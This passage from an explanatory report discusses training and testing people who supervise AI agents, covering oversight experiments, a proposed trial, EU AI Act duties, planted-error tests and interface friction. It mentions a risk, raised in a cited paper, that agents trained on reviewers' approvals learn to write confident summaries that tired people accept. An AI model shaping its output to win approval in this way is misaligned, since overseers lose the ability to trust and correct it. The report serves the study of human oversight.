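|---|---|---|
| Shared information before anyone asked for it | More often | No clear difference |
| Speed and success in photographing targets | Better | No clear difference |
| Recovered from the pilot's failures | More often | No improvement |
| Recovered from equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
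| Agreed they trusted the pilot after the last mission | No clear difference | More strongly |

The crews that practised with a forthcoming pilot changed their behaviour and recovered from more of its failures. The crews that received the warning kept their trust in the pilot through its failures but recovered no better than the control group. If Johnson and colleagues had judged the courses by the trust question alone, they would have favoured the less useful one. A longer trust questionnaire showed no difference between the groups.

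The result is less certain than it looks. Johnson and colleagues had predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with the pilot's failures. Neither prediction was correct, and they hadn't expected the improvement they found. That improvement is also based on few events, since each group of ten crews faced only 30 failures by the pilot.

The experiment also doesn't purely compare practice with a warning, because the calibration group practised with a faulty pilot too. A researcher immediately told them what was wrong and what to do, so they didn't have to work it out themselves. That may be one reason they were no better at recovering later.

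Johnson and colleagues measured whether a crew overcame a failure within a time limit, so their measure doesn't separate noticing the failure from dealing with it. The hijacking was the closest to a silent defect, because the pilot's reports looked normal. The main analysis combines the hijacking with the two misunderstandings, so the better result could come from noticing failures more often or from persisting longer.

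The benefits lasted through the missions that followed, but these took place on the same day. The benefits also didn't transfer to equipment failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training had covered one routine exchange, while the equipment failures required crews to invent new routes for information. Earlier experiments with all-human teams had prepared people for unfamiliar conditions by disrupting their routine during training.

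The developer in the shop can apply the useful habit from the coordination training. When she learns that the caching agent has introduced a rule about price changes, she can tell the bulk-update agent right away, without waiting for it to ask. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, a short message of this kind prevented most of the failures.

However, each crew had a single aircraft and worked with the pilot as a colleague. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment supervised several aircraft, but every operator was trained, so the results can't show the effect of training.

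### Practising with partners and with guidance

Cohen and Imada (2005), in *Agent-Based Training of Distributed Command and Control Teams*, asked whether people need human partners to practise with. They trained 60 four-person teams for about eight hours each in a command-and-control simulation. A third of the teams practised with human partners, a third with software agents and a third without partners. On the same final test, teams that had practised with agents did about as well as those that had practised with people, and both did substantially better than teams that had practised without partners.

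This helps course designers, because software partners are easier to schedule than colleagues and can repeat the same mistake for every trainee. It also suggests that supervisors should practise while agents are running, because reviewing one finished change at a time gives a developer no practice in keeping track of two changes that affect each other.

Trainers also have to decide how much to guide people. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies in which people played an open-ended design game with an AI assistant. Some players got early guidance on how to use the assistant, while the others learned at their own pace. The guided players worked with the AI much more consistently, but their designs were no better.

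*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a logistics task. Guidance again led to much more robust teamwork, and this time the guided teams also tended to score higher. The two papers are stronger evidence that guidance changes how people use an AI than that it improves what they produce. A supervisor also has to notice when the AI's work is wrong, so using it regularly isn't enough.

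Many of these experiments treat the AI as a member of the team. A review by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues similarly lists communication, coordination and adaptability among the skills people need, along with judging how far to trust the AI and monitoring their own thinking. But skills from human teams may not be the best model. In *TG of the Month*, the training group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society mentions people who work with dogs as an alternative, because the person often supervises. It also points out that supervising more agents demands more attention, so a course built around one agent may leave out the hardest part of the job.

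### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

If training people is slow, it would be simpler to give them a good procedure for checking an AI's work. Researchers in scalable oversight look for procedures that let people check AI systems that know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple such procedures in *Confirmation Bias*. The experiments used questions with two possible answers rather than agents editing files, but the participants, like supervisors, had to judge work they couldn't easily have done themselves.

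In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a 2023 model, which the researchers had described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
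3. They revised their estimate.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received six research suggestions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. Participants with the suggestions chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them. Because each person answered so many questions, the experiment practically rules out an improvement of more than a percentage point or two.

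GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Each participant spent about 16 hours on the research (48 × 20 minutes) but did only about as well as they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking.

Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants often searched for something that contradicted the AI, didn't find it, and took this as a sign that the AI was right. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

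The research had some value, since participants' confidence moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But the suggestions reduced people's confidence only in correct answers.

Part of the problem was that many of the suggestions were poor. Experts reviewed those for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged that, on average, only 39% would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had labelled "high priority", the share was 55%. Each question had at least one useful suggestion among its six, but participants who worked carefully through the list could still spend most of their 20 minutes on points that didn't matter.

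In an earlier experiment that tested a different procedure, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to an AI system. The system alone scored 75%, while participants who had its help scored 69%. Others first read its arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the system's own score. Recchia and colleagues report in a longer version of the paper that reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. This suggests an easy exercise for supervisors, who could ask one agent to argue that a merge is safe and another to argue that it isn't, though none of these studies tested it on code.

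Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a language model outperformed either alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly. Participants probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This raises the score but doesn't catch the model's mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, and it helps less as models' knowledge surpasses that of the people checking them.

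The experiments show that more effort can make a supervisor more confident without making her more accurate. They don't show that procedures for checking code are useless, because the participants were non-experts in difficult fields. A developer who knows her codebase should find contradictory evidence more easily.

### Why practice needs feedback

A warning, a procedure and practice with feedback would each give the developer something different.

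| Preparation | What it might involve in the shop | How she could still miss the stale price |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "Two changes can merge cleanly and still conflict." | She becomes more careful but doesn't know what to test. |
| Procedure | "List the rules each change introduces, and check the other change against them." | She overlooks the cache rule, or follows the steps without thinking. |
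| Practice with feedback | She approves a merge in an exercise, then sees a customer get the old price and learns why. | She learns to check caches but misses other kinds of conflict. |

A supervisor who is warned that an AI makes mistakes knows only that something may be wrong somewhere. Recchia and colleagues' participants and the crews in Johnson and colleagues' calibration group had all received this warning, but neither group had a good way to act on it.

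A procedure gives a supervisor steps to follow, but its writer has to foresee the problem. In an online course, Anthropic, which makes coding agents, advises people to give every task a rubric describing a successful result. A supervisor with a separate rubric for each pricing task would still miss the stale price. Anthropic also recommends giving an agent more freedom with a kind of task once it has done several such tasks well. This works only if the supervisor would have noticed any that it did badly.

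That is why supervisors learn poorly from ordinary experience. When the developer merges a silent defect, the tests pass, nobody complains that day, and she concludes that her way of checking works. If a customer reports the wrong price three weeks later, she may no longer remember what she checked or why she approved the merge. In an exercise, the trainer knows where the defect is and can show her within minutes which test would have exposed it.

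Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit this, since participants fixed more silent defects after feedback on their first three tasks. But the study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the exercise.

Feedback can also teach people too narrow a lesson. Bahner and colleagues' participants had encountered missed alarms and became better only at handling those. A course for the shop's developers should therefore vary the conflicts. In one exercise, two changes might handle a cached price inconsistently. In another, one agent might start storing prices in pence while a second writes a discount function for prices in pounds.

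### A trial with four groups

No published trial seems to have trained people to supervise several language-model agents that edit the same codebase or document. ParallelPilot's experiment couldn't separate the effect of its instructional video from that of the tool. A trial could separate training from interface by combining two kinds of each:

| | Ordinary interface | Interface that also lists design rules |
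|---|---|---|
| One-hour briefing | Group A | Group B |
| One hour of practice with feedback | Group C | Group D |

Everyone would spend an hour learning the same facts about how agents' changes can conflict. Groups A and B would read explanations and worked examples. Groups C and D would decide whether to approve recorded merges, then find out what they had missed.

The ordinary interface would show each agent's status, summary, changed lines and test results. The other interface would also list the rules that each change introduced or relied on, such as "any code that changes a price must clear the cached copy". The list should omit the decisive rule for some conflicts, because a real list would also be incomplete and people might trust it, as participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study seem to have trusted the green ticks.

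In the test, each participant would supervise three agents working on an online shop and decide on 12 merges. The experimenter would record the agents' work in advance so that everyone saw the same changes. All 12 would merge cleanly and pass the existing tests, but six would contain a planted semantic conflict. Three of these would resemble conflicts from the training, and three would be of a new kind, to show whether the lesson transfers.

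| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Detection | The share of the six conflicts that a participant explains correctly or exposes with a test |
| False alarms | The share of the six sound merges that she rejects |
| Situation awareness | Her answers when the experimenter freezes the session and hides the screen |
| Confidence | Her rating of each decision before she learns the result |
| Retention | The same measures four weeks later |

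Counting false alarms is essential, because a course can raise detection just by making people more suspicious. Suppose an untrained supervisor flags two of the six conflicts and one of the six sound merges. After a warning, she flags four conflicts and three sound merges. She catches twice as many conflicts, but the gap between her detection rate and her false-alarm rate is still 17 percentage points, so she is no better at telling good merges from bad ones. If she instead flagged four conflicts and one sound merge after practice, the gap would be 50 points, and she would have learned to tell them apart better.

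The retention test should also include an update to the agents. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can change from one week to the next without an announced update, so evidence about its behaviour goes out of date. They add that operators can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance has a defined baseline. A supervisor's training can go out of date in the same way. She may have learned to look for uncleared caches, but the new agents always clear them and have started to change the database format.

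Half of each group would return to the old agents and half to new ones that make different mistakes, to separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of updating the agents. If people did equally badly with both, they would need refresher training at regular intervals, but if they did badly only with the new agents, they would need it after each update.

The number of participants depends on which question the trial has to answer. Suppose detection rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, which is plausible when each person has only six conflicts to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point benefit of practice at the usual significance level, the trial needs

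4 × (2.8 × 26 ÷ 15)² ≈ 94 participants,

or about 24 per group. The same number would do for a 15-point benefit of the interface.

Testing whether practice changes the benefit of the interface by 15 points takes about four times as many people, roughly 380. If the interface's list of rules helped only people who had practised, a company that bought the interface without the training would gain little. If it helped only people who hadn't practised, the company could buy either the interface or the training, whichever was cheaper.

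Recruiting 380 developers for half a day, and again a month later, would be expensive. A first trial with about 100 could compare practice against a briefing, and one interface against the other. But because the groups would be split for the retention test, the trial could detect only large effects of an update.

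## Whether training should be required before deployment

Employers have to decide who may supervise agents before anyone has run such a trial. In the European Union, this is partly a legal question. The 2024 AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include those used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and safety components of regulated products, such as lifts.

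### What the AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, and its wording hasn't changed since the EU adopted it. As the website SAIG explains, providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anything unusual;
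- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). Supervisors of these systems must therefore be trained by the time they get the job. The Act doesn't specify how long the training should last, what it should cover or whether they have to pass a test.

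*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when a supervisor understands a system's limits well enough. A provider might try to meet the automation bias requirement by displaying a warning, but participants in Recchia and colleagues' study grew more confident in wrong answers despite one. The European Commission has to write guidelines on both articles, which may settle some of these questions.

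The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 14(5), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

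Article 4 is about AI literacy, the general knowledge people need to make informed decisions about AI. It applies to all AI systems, so it covers far more workplaces than the other two articles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened Article 4 in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

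The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. The Commission and the member states must now support companies' efforts, and the Commission must also publish practical examples.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for the listed purposes and 12 months for products.

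| Provision | Who has the duty | Which systems | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | All AI systems | Since 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14, design for oversight | Providers | High-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed purposes, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Article 26(2), suitable overseers | Deployers | High-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |

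If a high-risk system is already in use when these duties begin to apply, the duties cover it only once its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It isn't obvious whether replacing an agent's language model with a newer one would count as such a change.

### An office report and a job applicant's file

Mira and Ben, who share writing agents in a document, do ordinary office work. Their employer must support their AI literacy in some way, such as with a short course or written guidance, and take into account what they already know and how they use the agents. It doesn't have to test them or make them finish a course before they use the agents. The same is true of the developer in the online shop, as long as her software isn't part of a high-risk system. The shop could therefore charge customers the wrong price without breaking the Act's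 oversight rules.

An employer whose agents edit job applicants' files has stricter duties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score.

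Suppose three agents share this work. One writes the transcript, another corrects it, and a third scores the applicant. If the scoring agent reads the transcript before the correcting agent has finished, the file will contain an accurate transcript and a score based on the faulty one. This is the same kind of fault as the stale price, but here it may cause someone to miss out on a job.

To catch a score distorted by poor sound, a recruiter has to know that this can happen, see which version of the transcript the scoring agent used, have permission to disregard the score, and have time to listen to the recording. A course can teach her the first of these, but the rest depend on the software's designers and her employer.

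The employer may also get little help from the agents' documentation. If the agents came from three providers, each provider could describe its own agent's limits accurately and still leave out the conflict between the agents.

### Proof of competence before taking the role

One option is to keep people out of the role until they have shown that they can do it. Much of the reasoning for this comes from Gaube and colleagues, who define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Using a system doesn't automatically make someone able to oversee it. In their example of air traffic control, the controllers are highly trained in managing traffic and have also had some training on the AI tools' known limitations. They need both, because a controller who knows that a tool can fail must still be able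 to judge which flight path is safe.

Attending a course doesn't prove competence, so an employer would need a test. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a suitable method, in which an organisation plants known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and records whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses too many gets a break, a different task or more training. They propose this for people who already supervise agents, but it could also serve as an entrance test.

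A short test would be unreliable. Suppose an employer wants to accept supervisors who catch 80% of errors and reject those who catch only half. With five planted errors and a pass mark of four, 74% of the good supervisors would pass, but so would 19% of the weak ones. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 15, 80% of the good supervisors and only 2% of the weak ones would pass. The test also needs sound changes, to count how often supervisors flag correct work as wrong. Adding 20 of these would bring the total to 40 changes, which would take almost seven hours to review at ten minutes each.

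Testing supervisors with planted errors is worth the effort for a few recruiters whose decisions affect thousands of applicants, but excessive for everybody who edits a sales report with an agent. The employer should plant the errors in copies of the files, so that a missed one can't harm a real applicant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tests during normal work are a form of surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge people's performance. Supervisors might also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

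### How supervisors lose their skills

A supervisor who passes the test may no longer be competent a year later, because the agents may have changed and she may have lost skills she no longer uses. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare cases in which she has to take over.

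Mitchell and colleagues argue that this also happens to people who oversee AI agents. A recruiter who spends a year checking an agent's interview scores judges few interviews from scratch. She gradually loses her sense of what a good answer sounds like, so she accepts more wrong scores. If the provider uses her approvals to train the next version of the agent, that version may get better at writing confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The paper presents this last step as a risk but doesn't demonstrate it.

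The evidence for skill loss is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own reports of losing concentration, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Gaube and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. None of this shows how quickly someone supervising several agents would lose her skills.

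Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Their main remedy for disuse is to have supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. If a recruiter handles 30 interviews a week and assesses three of them unaided, at 40 minutes each, she spends two hours a week keeping up her skills. A developer could write some of the pricing code herself. Both would lose some of the time the agents save, and an employer who pays for a course may be less willing to pay for those hours every week.

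### Experts who first accepted a wrong analysis

Training can also fail because the supervisor can't see what she has learned to look for. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing coding agents on typical research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the measurements for each fly and then averaged across the flies. The results were within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed.

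In a made-up example, three flies move at speeds of 6, 12 and 18. Their average speed is 12, and an agent that measures only the middle fly also gets 12. If it measures only the fastest fly in the next recording, with the same speeds, its answer will be 50% too high.

These scientists knew far more about the subject than a course for supervisors could teach, but the output still misled them. They needed the record of the agent's steps to find out what it had done, and someone without their expertise could have read the same record without noticing the mistake.

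In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher had a quick way to check the data. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. A trainer could teach this check in a few minutes, but it doesn't catch every error. One programming language the lab uses counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

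The fieldwork shows that even experts can be misled by an agent's output. It can't show how much training would help, because Passi and Singh didn't compare trained and untrained people or measure how many errors the scientists missed.

Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor can intervene effectively only if she knows enough about the agent, can observe what it does and can control it. In the systems they observed, builders tended to focus on ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of the agent's work. They cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read, and training supervisors would not reduce that time much.

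They therefore want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and to show the few signs of trouble that matter for the task. For the applicant's file, that might be a note that the transcript has changed since the agent calculated the score. But designers have to know in advance which signs matter, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants did not find more errors when the display was clearer.

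### Slowing the supervisor down on purpose

Mitchell and colleagues propose what they call strategic friction, which means making the supervisor stop and think at chosen moments. They also suggest ways to save her attention for decisions that need it. Several of their ideas would suit the recruiter and the developer:

| Proposal | How it works | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | The supervisor records her own view before she sees the agent's | The recruiter rates an interview before the software shows her the score |
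| Reasoning probe | The software asks her a question before an important decision | Before merging, the developer answers "what assumption does this approval rest on?" |
| Action gating | The agent can't continue until she has explicitly checked something | No rejection letter goes out until the recruiter has confirmed that the score is up to date |
| Batch review | She reviews related changes together | The developer sees the cache and the bulk function side by side |

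Batch review looks like the most useful option when several agents work on the same document or code. Mitchell and colleagues describe it for a single agent that finishes a unit of work, but software could also group changes by the part of the product they affect, whichever agent made them. The developer would then see both pricing decisions together.

The reasoning probe depends more on training, because its usefulness depends on how specific the developer's answer is. If she answers "nothing else stores prices", she has a claim to check, and checking it would lead her to the cache. The software would also accept "the tests pass", but she would learn nothing from giving that answer.

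Friction also takes time. Three extra minutes on each of 40 daily approvals add up to two hours, so the developer could supervise fewer agents. If every action required an answer, she might tire like Turan's simulated reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users like systems less when the systems discourage overreliance. Passi and Singh add that the market often rewards agents that finish work smoothly over those whose work is easy to inspect, which gives builders a reason to leave friction out.

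The paper collects ideas from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and adds a few of its own. It doesn't test them on people supervising agents. Its argument for friction is reasonable, but before relying on friction, an employer should measure whether it helps supervisors catch more errors.

### Sharing the duty without losing track of it

Passi and Singh argue that oversight is also the deploying organisation's job, because better software can't help a supervisor who has too little time or isn't allowed to stop the agents. They want organisations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, order a rerun or contest a result, and to give those people time to do so. Organisations should also insist on access to the relevant logs when they buy an agent, so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after something goes wrong.

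Gaube and colleagues divide supervision into layers. In their hiring example, a hiring manager checks individual applicants. A technician monitors the system's results over time, for instance to spot shifts in particular groups' scores. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem concerns fairness. This division makes sense in hiring, because a recruiter who sees one low score at a time may never notice that applicants with a certain accent keep scoring low.

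When nobody organises the work like this, the supervisor may take the blame for failures she couldn't have prevented. Passi and Singh call such a person a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A training requirement could make this worse. If a trained recruiter has to approve 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, but her employer can point to her training certificate when she misses something. Article 26(2) offers some protection because it requires authority and support as well as training.

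Having more overseers also creates problems. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down everyone's role in the hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The rule on biometric identification reduces this risk by requiring each person to check separately. Dividing the work can also increase the training an organisation has to provide, because every layer needs someone competent, and a one-person company like Groth's can't divide the work.

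Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four fields, including medical diagnosis and automated insulin delivery. They found that it helped clarify responsibilities and expose gaps, but they didn't test whether it prevented harm. They also accept that overseeing systems of several agents in real time may be infeasible, in which case an organisation may have to restrict what the agents can do before using them.

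All three works recommend some training and disagree mainly about how much it can achieve without other changes. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Passi co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues.

### Literacy, tool instruction and tested skill

Whether training should come first depends on what kind of training it is.

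| Kind of training | What the shop's developer would learn | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| General literacy | AI agents make mistakes, and two sound changes can conflict | Very little |
| Tool instruction | How to see which files an agent has changed, and how to stop it | A new version of the software |
| Tested supervisory skill | How to find a conflict such as the stale price | New agents that make different mistakes, or lack of practice |

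General AI literacy is useful for everyone, but there is little reason to delay ordinary office work for it. Half a day of training for each employee in a company of 200 would take 100 working days. The Omnibus's weaker duty is defensible here, since Mira and Ben can learn while they work and still approve each change to their text. It would be a poor basis for letting someone supervise agents that change applicants' files.

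People should be trained on the tool before they run agents that can change shared work directly, because someone who doesn't know how to stop an agent can't supervise it, however well they understand AI in general. The training can be short, but they need new training whenever an update changes the controls.

A skills test is worth requiring where a missed error could seriously harm someone or would be hard to reverse. If four recruiters each spend three days on practice and a test, that takes 12 working days, far less than half a day for everyone. They would need to be tested again after a major change to the agents and at regular intervals in between. The experiments on training don't yet show how long those intervals should be, or that any particular course would enable most people to pass.

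If well-trained recruiters with enough time still miss half the planted errors, more training is unlikely to make the system safe. The employer could instead have the agents work on each file in turn, so that no agent calculates a score before the transcript is final. If that doesn't help enough, the employer should stop using agents to score applicants.
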